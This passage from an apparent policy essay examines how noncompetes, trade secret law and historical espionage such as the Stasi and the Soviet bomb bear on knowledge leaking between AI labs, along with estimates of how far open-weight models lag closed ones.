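Firms keeping more inventions secret may explain a little of the fall in patents, but probably not much. If employees can't leave for a rival, a secret is safer and a patent less necessary. Johnson and colleagues looked at drugs and medical devices, where products are so easy to reverse-engineer that firms patent almost everything. Patents fell there too, though that result is statistically borderline. They also checked how often listed companies reported valuable trade secrets in their annual filings, and stricter enforcement of noncompetes barely changed this.

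The evidence that knowledge stopped spreading is suggestive but not conclusive. Inventors made 3.5 percent fewer moves between firms after an average tightening of noncompete rules. Patenting fell most in the fields of technology where movement fell most. Patents that built on other American companies' work declined more than patents that didn't, as one would expect if fewer people were carrying ideas between firms, but the difference over the full ten years could be chance.

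A 3.5 percent fall in moves also looks small next to a 16 percent fall in patents. Perhaps a few moves spread a lot of knowledge. Or noncompetes may reduce patenting in other ways, for instance by stopping a start-up with a good idea from hiring the people it needs to grow. Nobody has ruled out this second explanation, so the whole decline in patents can't yet be treated as a measure of the knowledge that people take with them when they change jobs.

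Johnson and colleagues left California out of their main estimate because its patenting grew so fast during the dot-com boom that no other state made a sensible comparison. They also left out Washington and Vermont. Adding the three states back made the effect larger, if anything. Still, the best evidence on noncompetes and invention comes mainly from places without frontier labs.

### What established firms did with captive staff

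Everything so far counts against noncompetes. The argument for them is that a company will spend more on research if departing employees can't take the results to a competitor. Suppose a firm pays for two years of failed experiments, and the researcher who ran them then joins a competitor. The competitor gets the lessons for the price of a salary. A firm that expects this may not fund the experiments.

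Johnson and colleagues found support for this argument in the accounts of listed companies. An average tightening of noncompete rules raised companies' research and development spending, relative to their assets, by 10.4 percent and left spending on buildings and equipment unchanged. But the same companies' patents fell by 26.8 percent, perhaps because they were learning less from other companies.

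Jeffers (2024), in *The Impact of Restricting Labor Mobility on Corporate Investment and Entrepreneurship*, also found that established firms invested more after states strengthened noncompete enforcement. The paper combined employment histories from LinkedIn, which records only the jobs that people choose to list, with changes in state law that came mostly from state supreme courts. Fewer employees left after enforcement was strengthened, especially in knowledge-intensive occupations. Firms that relied on such people invested more, but in physical capital. Johnson and colleagues read the paper as showing no change in research spending.

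According to Marx and Fleming, the economist Garmaise found the opposite again in a study of listed companies and their executives, with research spending lower where noncompetes were enforceable. Garmaise's explanation was that people who can't take their skills elsewhere put less effort into acquiring them, which makes research a worse investment for the employer. These studies used different legal changes and samples, so they don't necessarily contradict one another, but they can't be combined into an estimate for an AI lab. The best reading is that stronger enforcement can raise an established firm's own investment, but it's unclear when it does or what the firm spends the money on.

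Noncompetes may also affect which research a firm is willing to try. According to Johnson and colleagues, Conti (2014) used legal changes in Texas and Florida and found that stricter enforcement led companies to take on riskier projects. That makes sense if firms are reluctant to gamble on a breakthrough when a rival could hire away the people behind it. But the study covers only two states, and Florida's legislature debated its changes openly beforehand, so firms there, unlike those in Michigan, could have lobbied or prepared for them.

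Other evidence conflicts with this. Xiao (2022), also summarised by Johnson and colleagues, found that in medical devices stricter enforcement encouraged inventions that built on existing knowledge and discouraged those that departed from it. Reinmuth and Rockall found that the most novel patents declined most. A company may well start more high-risk projects when its staff can't leave, but succeed at fewer of them because it hires fewer people with unfamiliar ideas. Nobody has directly tested whether this explains the conflicting results.

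Jeffers found fewer new firms in the affected sectors, and Johnson and colleagues found a 3.1 percent drop in new business openings in innovative industries and a 7 percent drop in the jobs those openings created. But a later comparison of Michigan with states that never enforced noncompetes found no effect on how often start-ups appeared, and somewhat more jobs at those that did appear.

### Noncompete law and DeepMind's paid leave

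The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted a near-total national ban on noncompetes in April 2024, but a federal court in Texas set it aside that August, before it took effect. The FTC appealed, then dropped the appeal in September 2025. It can still challenge individual companies' noncompetes.

That leaves the matter to the states, which are moving in different directions. By July 2023 Minnesota had joined California, Oklahoma and North Dakota as exceptions to the general rule that noncompetes can be enforced, according to Economic Innovation Group. Florida passed a law in 2025 that lets employers hold highly paid staff to noncompetes of up to four years. A frontier lab that wanted to lock in its researchers could now move to Florida, if the researchers were willing to move there too.

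English courts enforce a noncompete if it goes no further than is reasonable to protect the employer's legitimate interests. In 2023 the British government proposed limiting noncompetes to three months but did not legislate. In November 2025 the next government published a working paper with options ranging from a time limit to a complete ban.

The British rule matters here because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that DeepMind was using six-month noncompetes for some staff working on its Gemini models and noncompetes of up to a year for some senior researchers, and that it kept paying people during that period. Google said it used noncompetes selectively and that its contracts were in line with the market. A former DeepMind research director who had moved to Microsoft wrote publicly that DeepMind staff were contacting him in despair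 to ask how to get out of their noncompetes.

The research group Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed for the same result halved every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that pace, a researcher who sat out for a year would return to a field that needed about a third as much. Much of what they knew about their old employer's best methods would be out of date or public, though their judgement about which experiments tend to fail would probably last longer. A year's leave also takes a skilled person out of the whole field, which a trade secret injunction usually doesn't.

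People can wait out a noncompete only if someone pays for the wait. In 2006 Vic Gundotra left Microsoft for Google and agreed not to start for a year, under financial terms that neither side disclosed. Most engineers can't afford to sit out a year, but leading AI researchers can, and a lab that badly wants one can make the offer a year early. DeepMind's noncompetes therefore look better suited to delaying a leak than to preventing a move.

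It's less clear whether a noncompete would be enforceable against a DeepMind researcher who leaves London for San Francisco. California's statute voids noncompetes wherever the employee signed them, but an English court doesn't have to apply that statute to an English contract. Michigan's experience suggests that the most sought-after people are the most likely to try such a move.

### When employers agreed not to poach

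California's employers can't enforce noncompetes, so they have looked for other ways to keep staff. A common one is to pay people partly in shares that they forfeit if they leave too soon. Some employers also secretly agreed with competitors not to recruit each other's employees.

From about 2005, Apple, Google and several other Silicon Valley companies agreed not to approach one another's employees about jobs. In September 2010 the US Department of Justice sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar over these agreements, arguing that they restrained competition for skilled workers. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing and promised to stop. Employees then brought a class action, which four of the companies settled for $415 million in 2015.

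These firms were among those that gained most from engineers moving freely between companies in California, yet according to the government they were willing to break the law to limit that movement. Gilson's argument helps explain why. A region may gain when knowledge spreads among its companies, but each company would rather learn from its rivals than have them learn from it. Each would especially like to keep its best people and hold down their pay.

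The case matters for any plan to slow leakage between AI labs by agreement. Even if two labs sincerely believed that poaching makes their race more dangerous, a pact not to recruit from each other would still look to a regulator much like the one between Apple and Google. It would also hold down researchers' pay, which gives outsiders good reason to doubt the labs' sincerity. A lab can decide on its own not to recruit from a rival, but it gets into legal trouble if the two labs agree on it.

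### How far the findings reach AI labs

The finding most likely to apply to AI labs is that restricting job moves slows the spread of knowledge between firms. Job moves fell after Michigan began allowing noncompetes and rose after Hawaii banned them for tech workers. Noncompetes had the most effect on specialists whose skills are worth most to a direct competitor, and AI researchers fit that description.

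Michigan's switch from a complete ban on noncompetes to enforcing them cut inventors' job moves by only 8.1 percent, according to the published estimate. If California made the same change and AI researchers responded like Michigan's inventors, about eleven in twelve moves between labs would still happen. Those moves might happen later, and specialists might respond more strongly, but enforcing noncompetes wouldn't stop knowledge from leaking between labs.

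Most labs also don't face a change in noncompete rules. Most of the leading American labs already work under California's ban on noncompetes, so free movement is already part of the competition between them. It can't explain why one Californian lab hurries more than another, or why the pressure rises from one year to the next. DeepMind's noncompetes offer a contrast, but DeepMind differs from its rivals in too many other ways for the comparison to prove much.

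This evidence is also hard to apply to AI labs because the effect on patents built up over ten years, in industries where a product may last that long, whereas an AI lab's advantage can disappear within months. Patents are also a poor guide to what labs know, since a patent count doesn't include training methods that labs keep secret.

None of these studies measured safety, including how long firms tested their products or whether a company began to cut corners after losing an engineer to a competitor. Any link from their findings on patents and investment to safety pressure is an inference, and the findings can be used to argue that leaks raise that pressure or that they lower it.

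Johnson and colleagues found that firms that can hold on to their staff spend more on research, which fits the idea that leakage gives a lab less reason to race towards its next discovery. But they also found more invention overall where people moved freely. Free movement might therefore give each lab slightly less reason to pursue any particular breakthrough while the whole industry reaches dangerous capabilities sooner, leaving less time for safety research to keep up. Either finding alone would give a misleading picture of how free movement affects safety.

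Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and others have since founded Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. An enforceable noncompete could have delayed all three. Having fewer labs might have reduced the pressure to race, or it might have given the leading lab a longer lead. We can't tell which from the start-up studies, because they count new firms but don't examine how existing firms responded.

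Noncompetes also bind people who want to leave for reasons of conscience. In California, a researcher who thinks their employer is careless can move to a lab they trust more, and an employer that knows this has some reason to listen. Under a twelve-month noncompete, the researcher can still resign but would have to spend a year away from the work they were worried about.

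## What industrial espionage and trade secret law did in other industries

Studies of job moves can't show what a departing engineer took along, but the Stasi, East Germany's secret police and intelligence service, logged the technical secrets that its informants sent home from the West. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used the log to estimate that without the spying, East German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower relative to West Germany's at the end of the Cold War. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) puts the return on the spying at roughly 10 billion euros a year.

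### The Stasi's log

Western countries restricted exports of advanced technology to the communist bloc, so East German companies turned to the Stasi for what they couldn't buy, and some sent it wish lists. In an earlier version of the study, Glitz and Meyersson (2017) describe a November 1986 request from Carl Zeiss Jena, an optics company, for documents and samples of the 1-megabit memory chip. In 1988, informants delivered much of what the company had requested.

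The log covers 189,725 items that arrived between 1968 and 1989. Stasi evaluators tagged each one with keywords, such as "microelectronics" or "metallurgy". Glitz and Meyersson matched the most common keywords to 16 industrial sectors and could then assign 151,627 items to a sector. About two-thirds of those concerned computers, electronics and office equipment. The median informant supplied four items, but one man at the East German embassy in Washington sent 5,344.

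For each sector, the economists counted how many items arrived over three years for every million euros of output. They then checked whether the sector's productivity gap with West Germany narrowed over the next three years. They used total factor productivity, which is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital. They adjusted for each side's patenting, the initial gap and lasting differences between sectors. Sectors that received more secrets caught up faster.

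The Stasi may have sent spies wherever it expected productivity to change anyway, so Glitz and Meyersson reran the analysis using only variation from informants already in place in 1970, and again using informants who stopped reporting, often perhaps because they had retired or lost their jobs. Both methods gave larger effects than the main estimate. They also checked 18 other developed countries that had received none of the secrets. If the information the Stasi collected merely tracked West German innovation, those countries' productivity gaps with West Germany should have moved with it too, but overall they didn't.

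The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. The same two economists used the same log to produce three estimates of how much wider the gap would have been without spying. Their 2017 working paper implied about 6 percent. The Barcelona School of Economics' *The benefits of industrial espionage* gave 9.5 percent for a later draft, and the published figure works out at about 15 percent.

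Most of the stolen material was probably useless. From 1980 the Stasi graded many items for quality, and it rated only 2.8 percent of the graded items "very valuable". These had by far the largest effect on productivity, while the middling grades, which made up most of the haul, had no detectable effect. Items with low grades also seemed to help, which doesn't fit the pattern. Still, the number of files taken is probably a poor measure of a theft's importance.

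Stolen secrets also helped East Germany most where it was already close to the West. In the closest quarter of cases, an extra item narrowed the gap three times as much as in the next-closest quarter. Where East Germany lagged furthest, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. Presumably its engineers could use a stolen design only if they already understood most of the technology around it. If AI is similar, a leak helps the runner-up more than it helps a lab several years behind.

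### Stealing instead of inventing

East German sectors that received more secrets later filed fewer patents. In the working paper, a one-standard-deviation increase in stolen information was associated with about 0.16 fewer patent applications per million euros of output, roughly half the average. Patents are only a proxy for research, and the result is borderline in one of the two statistical tests. But it fits what historians had already reported about the Stasi's effect on East German science.

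Some of the gain from spying replaced progress the thief would have made alone. Glitz and Meyersson simulated an East Germany with no spies, first holding its patenting fixed and then letting it rise in response. The extra research offset about a quarter of the loss from not spying.

The Stasi targeted computing and electronics more than any other sector, but East Germany still fell further behind. West German productivity in the sector was 376 percent higher than East Germany's in 1972 and 416 percent higher in 1989. The working paper estimates that without spying it would have been 562 percent higher. "It's not a strategy to become a world leader," Meyersson said in an interview quoted by OODA Loop. In the same piece, the historian Kristie Macrakis says that East Germany managed to reverse-engineer IBM's main computer of the 1960s but got stuck on the advanced memory chips of the 1980s.

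The theft had no measurable effect on West German productivity or patenting. East and West German companies mostly sold to different customers, so a West German firm could have a design stolen without losing sales. Glitz and Meyersson say the result might differ if the two sides competed in the same market. AI labs often compete for the same customers, so this finding is the least likely to carry over to them.

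### Stronger trade secret laws

West German firms had little reason to react to the Stasi, but American firms had to decide how to respond when the law began to protect their secrets better. The Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that states began adopting in 1981, defines trade secrets, misappropriation and the penalties for it. New York is now the only state without a version of it, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026).

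States adopted the act in different years, and companies had laboratories in different states. Png (2017), in *Secrecy and Patents*, used these differences to compare companies whose research gained more protection with companies whose research gained less. States might have passed the act because of trends in patenting, so Png also used their adoption of three other model laws from the same period to predict when they would adopt it. The act was associated with 38.6 percent fewer patents after one year and with smaller reductions later.

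That doesn't necessarily mean firms invented less. In Png's model, a product combines several technologies, and the company chooses between a patent and secrecy for each one. A competitor can invent around a patented technology with probability α, or reverse-engineer a secret one with probability ρλ, where ρ depends on the technology and λ is lower where trade secret law is stronger. The case for patenting depends on ρλ − α. Suppose ρ is 0.8 and α is 0.4. Under a weak law, with λ at 0.9, a competitor could reverse-engineer the secret 72 percent of the time, so a patent, at 40 percent, is much safer. If a new law cuts λ to 0.5, the risk to the secret also falls to 40 percent, and the company chooses secrecy because it costs less.

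Stronger protection also makes more products worth selling, and each new product brings some patents. Png suggests that firms switched to secrecy quickly but took longer to bring out new products, which would explain why the drop in patenting shrank after the first year. The drop was also larger among companies in places that enforced noncompetes weakly.

Research spending is a better guide to whether firms were trying to invent more. In *Law and Innovation*, a companion study covering 1979 to 1998, Png (2017) found that the act was associated with 3.2 percent more research spending at the average pharmaceutical company and 3.1 percent more at the average maker of computers and office equipment. Makers of soap and industrial machinery showed no significant change. High-tech firms apparently invest more when they expect to keep their secrets, but the effect is small.

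### Blocking a job to protect a secret

Besides punishing the misuse of secrets, some courts tried to prevent it. Under the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, a judge can bar someone from a new job if they couldn't do it without drawing on their old employer's secrets. The best-known case began in 1994, when William Redmond left PepsiCo to work on sports drinks at Quaker. A court in Illinois barred him from the job for about five months, even though he hadn't signed a noncompete and had promised Quaker not to reveal anyone else's secrets. An appeals court endorsed the reasoning in 1995.

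*Trade secrets and innovation* (Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay, 2018) followed 353,889 American inventors between 1976 and 2003 and compared those in states whose courts accepted the inevitable disclosure doctrine with those elsewhere. After a state accepted it, inventors there produced 4 to 6 percent fewer citation-weighted patents. Comparing Illinois only with similar Midwestern states gave a fall of about 7 percent. The fall was no longer statistically significant after five years, partly because fewer inventors remained in the data. Rulings that rejected the doctrine had no detectable effect, as expected, since they left the law unchanged.

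Comparing whole states rather than individual inventors gives a much larger estimate, about 25 percentage points. This estimate deserves less weight because the method can't account for changes in who was working in each state.

Contigiani and colleagues tried to work out why patents fell. Part of the reason was that companies kept more inventions secret, but patents also fell in a group of inventions where that switch was unlikely. They found no support for the explanation that inventors moved less and so ideas stopped mixing. Their results fit best with the explanation that inventors had less reason to impress other employers, who could no longer easily hire them, though they admit they couldn't test this sharply. Johnson and colleagues, who studied noncompetes, also found that patenting fell when movement was restricted, but they saw some signs that this was because ideas had stopped spreading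 between firms.

The results for inevitable disclosure are also contested. Png notes that some other studies link the doctrine to more patenting and some to less, depending on the sample and how the researchers code the rulings.

Png's results and those of Contigiani and colleagues don't necessarily conflict, because they studied laws that do different things. The uniform act mainly makes it harder to misuse information, while the inevitable disclosure doctrine stops people from working where they want. Png's research spending figures suggest that protecting information encourages investment a little, but keeping employees who know that information from leaving may discourage them.

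### The Soviet bomb

The most famous theft of technical secrets gave the Soviet Union, which was determined to catch up with the United States, the complete design of a working atomic bomb. Soviet spies took about 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the bomb, according to the essay *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*. The two most important spies, the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, both acted mainly out of political conviction.

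The most valuable secret was the implosion design, in which explosives squeeze a core of plutonium until it sets off a chain reaction. The United States and Britain had bought up much of the world's high-quality uranium ore, so the Soviet Union lacked enough for the simpler kind of bomb and could use plutonium to get around the shortage. Soviet scientists copied the design for their first bomb, and they could be fairly confident that it wasn't an American trick because two spies had supplied it.

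They tested that bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. The historian David Holloway reports estimates that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence. By those estimates, spying saved two or three of the six or seven years the Soviet Union would otherwise have needed after the American test. Holloway also thinks Soviet scientists used the material well because they were already so advanced. Glitz and Meyersson found much the same in East German industry.

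Another historian, Michael Gordin, is less sure that the spies saved any time. Soviet scientists checked the stolen data laboriously, partly because the project's leaders feared execution if the first test failed. But Gordin accepts that the data greatly reduced their uncertainty. The essay agrees with Holloway because checking a design is usually easier than inventing one, which seems right. It acknowledges that the estimate of two to three years is a subjective judgement.

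Some of what looks like a gain from espionage may have come from published information. In August 1945 the US government released the Smyth Report, an official account of the Manhattan Project, partly to make clear what its former employees could discuss. Soviet engineers used it as a checklist of problems to solve.

The United States responded to the Soviet test by speeding up its own weapons program. In January 1950 President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue, and the American stockpile grew from about 170 weapons in 1949 to more than 1,000 by 1953. Fuchs confessed that same January, but most of the debate about the hydrogen bomb had already taken place. American leaders were reacting mainly to the Soviet test, which would have come a few years later without any spies.

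The clampdown on information had more to do with the leak itself. In 1946 the public learned that Alan Nunn May, a British physicist, had spied for the Soviet Union, which may have reduced the chances of putting nuclear weapons under international control. That August, Congress passed a law that made most information about nuclear weapons secret by default and cut off even Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb. The historian Alex Wellerstein warns other fields that "once the controls come in, they don't go away fast". Controls can also backfire. The United States deported Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born aerospace engineer, over unproven claims that he was a spy, and he went on to build missiles for China.

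Secrecy may also have harmed safety. The essay cites an argument that secrecy helped the United States build a large hydrogen-bomb arsenal without seriously studying the catastrophic risks of using it. The argument is plausible, but it's hard to separate the effect of secrecy from the effects of hurry and hostility in the early Cold War.

### Waymo and Uber

Waymo and Uber's dispute over self-driving cars is closer to the situation of AI labs. Both were well-funded American companies competing to develop a technology that could kill people if they rushed it.

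Anthony Levandowski was a senior engineer on Google's self-driving car project, which became Waymo. Waymo alleged that in December 2015 he downloaded more than 14,000 confidential files, including circuit board designs for lidar, the laser sensor the cars use to map their surroundings. He left the next month and started Otto, a self-driving truck company, which Uber bought later in 2016. Waymo grew suspicious partly because a supplier accidentally copied it on an email showing an Otto circuit board that looked a lot like Waymo's. Waymo sued Uber in February 2017.

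Judge William Alsup soon barred Levandowski from working on lidar at Uber, and Uber fired him. The companies settled in February 2018, on the fifth day of the trial. Uber gave Waymo 0.34 percent of its shares, worth about $245 million, and promised not to use Waymo's confidential information. Uber's chief executive expressed regret about how the company had handled the matter but said he didn't believe Uber had used any of Waymo's secrets.

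Some later evidence points the other way. In 2019 Uber told investors that an independent expert reviewing its software under the settlement had made adverse findings about certain functions. Uber said it might have to redesign them or pay for a licence. Levandowski pleaded guilty in 2020 to taking one file, which tracked the Google project's weekly progress, goals and obstacles. A judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, but President Trump pardoned him in January 2021 before he served any of it.

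Whatever Uber gained, it remained far behind Waymo, because lidar designs were only a small part of what it needed. The New York Times reported in March 2018 that Uber's cars in Arizona were struggling to average 13 miles between human interventions, while Waymo said its cars in California averaged about 5,600. The companies drove on different roads and may have counted interventions differently, but those differences could hardly explain a gap of several hundredfold.

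Uber was in a hurry well before it bought Otto. In 2015 it hired about 40 people from a robotics centre at Carnegie Mellon University. In December 2016 it put self-driving cars on the streets of San Francisco without the permit California required. When California revoked the cars' registrations, Uber moved them to Arizona.

On March 18, 2018, five weeks after the settlement, one of those cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated, mainly blamed the operator, who was looking at a phone. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators badly and having an inadequate safety culture. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

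Uber, the company accused of receiving the secrets, did cut corners, but nothing in the public record links that to the secrets. Levandowski had been gone for ten months when the crash happened. Uber's haste looks more like that of a company far behind, and the trailing players in the race experiment described at the start behaved the same way. If the files had closed the gap, Uber might have felt less need to rush, or it might have put more cars on the road sooner.

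### What a robbed lab should expect

If theft saved a rival lab the same share of its time as it may have saved the Soviet bomb program, a catch-up time of nine months would fall to between five and six. Most leaks would probably save less time, because Soviet scientists received the design of a whole working bomb, which is closer to getting a model's weights and training recipe than to hearing about one clever method.

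A rival that does little research of its own is likely to benefit from stolen secrets for one generation of models. East Germany had to keep stealing to keep up, and it still lost ground in the fastest-moving field. But a follower with strong scientists, such as the leading AI labs' nearest rivals, can copy once and then stay close. The Soviet Union tested a two-stage hydrogen bomb in 1955, only three years after the United States.

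There is less evidence about how the victim responds. The United States sped up, but it was responding to a test the whole world could detect, and a lab whose secrets leak quietly has no comparable event to react to. Png's figures suggest that weaker trade secret protection makes high-tech firms invest a few percent less in research, which is too little to slow a race much. However, Png studied lasting changes in the law, not how a company responds to theft.

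Tightening security is the response to theft with the clearest precedent, at least when the victim is a government. Waymo's best-documented response was to sue. In late 2017, while the lawsuit was under way, it also began running some cars in Arizona without anyone in the driver's seat, but there's no public evidence that the theft sped up that decision or changed how thoroughly Waymo tested its cars beforehand.

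## Estimating how far a leak moves a rival

Historians can estimate how much time spying saved the Soviet bomb program because they know when the Soviets first tested a bomb and roughly what the spies had supplied. Nobody has a comparable estimate for an AI lab. Making one would require knowing the rival's catch-up time before and after the leak. Both depend on what would happen if the leader stopped, and leading labs don't stop for long enough to find out. Researchers have instead measured how far apart the released models are and made rough estimates of how much copying helps. A formula from November 2026 converts a lead into a catch-up time, but it relies on some strong assumptions.

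### How far behind the followers are

Most published estimates of lags compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which companies run on their own servers. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so people often use the same figures as a measure of how far behind China is.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's raw lag as the number of days between the first time a publicly available closed model scored as high on a common index and the release of the open model's weights. By that measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, was 64 days behind at its release on November 4, 2026. Meta's Llama 3.1 had been 71 days behind at its release, and DeepSeek-R1 130 days. By December 3, Kimi was 93 days behind because 29 days had passed and it was still the best open model. A lag measured on release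 day therefore makes the follower look closer than it is between releases.

Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on an index that combines many benchmarks, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives 4.4 months, based on how long a task the models can complete. The best open model was six to seven months behind in hacking skills in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and open models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly. In *how far behind are open models*, a comparison with private benchmarks, whose owners keep the questions secret, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applies to Epoch AI's four months, the true lag is closer to seven or eight months.

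It is unclear whether the gap between open and closed models is widening or closing. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that it had widened slightly since October 2025. In Mozilla's data it is closing, because the length of task that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that the choice of scale can determine whether a gap shrinks. On a test with a maximum score, the gap must eventually close as both models approach that maximum. If two models score 90 and 95 percent, and a year later 98 and 99, the gap has shrunk from five points to one, but the weaker model still makes twice as many mistakes. Measuring the lag in months avoids this problem, because stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change the date on which the leader passed a given score.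 The lag still depends on which skills the test covers, as the longer lag in hacking shows.

### Why a lag doesn't show how much leaked

OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Several labs followed within months, sometimes with several times less training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). DeepSeek-R1 came out the following January, 130 days after o1 by Raschka's count. But Buck and Anders date the work behind o1, known as Q*, to November 2023 at the latest, which puts DeepSeek about 14 months behind. Comparing release dates misses the ten months during which OpenAI kept the work to itself, and Raschka warns of the same problem in the latest figures.

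The quick response to o1 doesn't show that anything leaked, either. Epoch AI describes a "four-minute mile" effect, in which one lab's breakthrough convinces the others that they can do it too, so they put a lot of effort into it. Similarly, a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although little about it was public. Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors already knew about o1's method, which would mean that much less had leaked than OpenAI believed.

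Lags also don't match how easily we would expect knowledge to reach each follower. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on December 1, 2026, much further behind than Kimi. Amazon recruits in the same labour market as the leading American labs, and its engineers are more likely than Moonshot's to have friends at those labs. If the lag mainly reflected leakage, Amazon should be less far behind than Moonshot.

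The labs' computing power gives a rough idea of how large a gap there is to explain. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If computing power doubles every six months, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute has what the leader had about 20 months ago. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), a study from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that a leading American lab has only about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, which would be a lead of about 11 months at the same doubling rate.

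So if chips were all that mattered, the followers should be 11 to 20 months behind, but on most tests they are 2 to 7 months behind. The difference might be anywhere from 4 to 18 months. Leaks could explain part of it, but so could published papers, distillation, rented or smuggled chips, and the followers' own ideas.

### What copying and distillation are worth

Copying narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. Epoch AI points out that a tenfold difference in compute remains tenfold if both labs learn the same trick. Ideas travel both ways, because researchers move between richer and poorer labs and a leading lab can read whatever its followers publish, which is a lot if their models are open.

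Copying also takes time. A follower that understood a new method on the day its rival released a model would still need perhaps three months of training to use it, and the leader would keep improving its own models in the meantime. In practice, the follower would also have to find out which details matter. MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more of their compute on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that they can't just copy finished recipes. Epoch AI doubts that copying innovations could make up for a tenfold gap in compute.

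Distillation looks more powerful. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on R1's outputs, starting from Qwen models made by the Chinese company Alibaba. On MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, this took several orders of magnitude less training compute than reaching the same score without distillation. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the reduction was only several-fold.

Such narrow results can mislead, so Epoch AI also looked for cases that cover a broader range of skills. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only one of the methods involved, so this result sets an upper limit on distillation's effect. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it.

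If "several times" means four, and compute doubles every six months, distillation is equivalent to about a year of the leader's growth in compute. That would be enough to explain most of the missing months in the comparison above, even if no employees had left. This estimate is in tension with Toner's doubt that distillation is the main reason the gap is so small, though both rest on patchy evidence.

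Distilling a model takes little data. Developers have distilled R1 with around 4 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have been able to collect 100 billion from Claude. But a student model much smaller than its teacher performs much worse. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8 percent, while its 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6 percent and its 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 28.9 percent. Distilled models may also do better on benchmarks than in general use. A lab that wants a model to reason well in many settings probably still has to run large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error.

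Distillation also affects how much other leaks help a rival, because it doesn't pass on training methods. Buck and Anders note that open-weight models probably get a good deal of their performance from distillation, so their scores make their developers' algorithms look closer to the frontier than they are. A follower four months behind on benchmarks might be a year behind in its training methods. Hiring the right researcher would then help it more than one would expect from the four-month gap.

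### How much of a lab's edge is secret

Buck, who follows the AI companies from outside and hears a lot of gossip, guesses that access to one company's private information would be as useful as seeing everything semi-public about AI 2.5 months early. The median view among the company employees Buck asked was similar.

That figure can't be used directly to estimate the effect of a leak, because it values information by how much it helps someone make AI safer. Buck ranks algorithms and architecture as the least useful kind of inside knowledge for that purpose, but a rival lab would presumably rank them much higher. The 2.5 months also doesn't measure how long a secret lasts, since the guess covers some things that outsiders soon learn and others that they never do. A single hire wouldn't bring all of a lab's inside knowledge, because labs keep some projects secret from most of their staff.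 Still, Buck thinks a technical employee closes more than half of the information gap between an outside researcher and the chief executive.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses the benchmark scores of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to estimate how much of the variation came from training compute, from progress shared by the whole field and from the company that made the model. Company-specific effects explained 14 to 18 percent of the differences in performance. For the best models, compute explained 80 to 90 percent of performance.

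The 14 to 18 percent describes differences among hundreds of models, most of them small, and doesn't apply to the gap between any two labs. It therefore doesn't show that a lab whose secrets all leaked would lose about 15 percent of its lead. The company effect is whatever makes one developer's models consistently better than their compute would predict, including good engineering, good data and the use of a stronger model as a teacher, so it doesn't measure secrets alone. A lab that distilled a rival's model would appear to have secrets of its own. The company effect also leaves out any real secret that had already reached every lab, because that would count as shared progress.

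The study does estimate what drove progress in the best models. On the scale that Mertens and colleagues used, performance rose by about 2.5 points from Llama 2 70B, the top scorer at the start, to GPT-4.5, the top scorer at the end. Extra compute added 2.9 points, shared progress 0.7 and company-specific technique 0.3, while differences between the two individual models subtracted 1.3. A rival that obtained every technique but no more chips would have had only a small part of what produced GPT-4.5.

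Comparing two particular labs is much harder. The study's coefficients imply that DeepSeek would need about 4.6 times as much compute as OpenAI to get the same result, but the margin of error includes no advantage at all. Mertens and colleagues also relied on outside estimates of how much compute the large proprietary models used. They left reasoning models out of their main analysis, which is a serious omission here because o1 is the best recent example of a technique that gave one lab a lead. When they included ten such models as a check, compute remained the largest factor but explained less of the progress at the frontier.

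### From a lead to a catch-up time

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents a model that connects a raw lead with a catch-up time. Gan, an economist whose model of racing labs came up at the start, designed this model for two rival countries that might agree to pause AI development, but the same equations can describe two labs.

The follower advances at speed a + δG, where a is the speed of its own research, G is the capability gap between it and the leader, and δ is the share of that gap that diffusion closes each month. Diffusion includes everything the follower picks up from the leader's work, so it's much broader than leakage.

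Now suppose the leader halts. The gap shrinks at the rate a + δG, and as it shrinks there is less left to copy, so the follower slows down. Its speed decays at the rate δ, and after T months it is (a + δG)e^(−δT), where G is the gap on the day of the halt. When the follower draws level there is nothing left to copy, so its speed must then be exactly a. Setting the two equal and solving for T gives the catch-up time:

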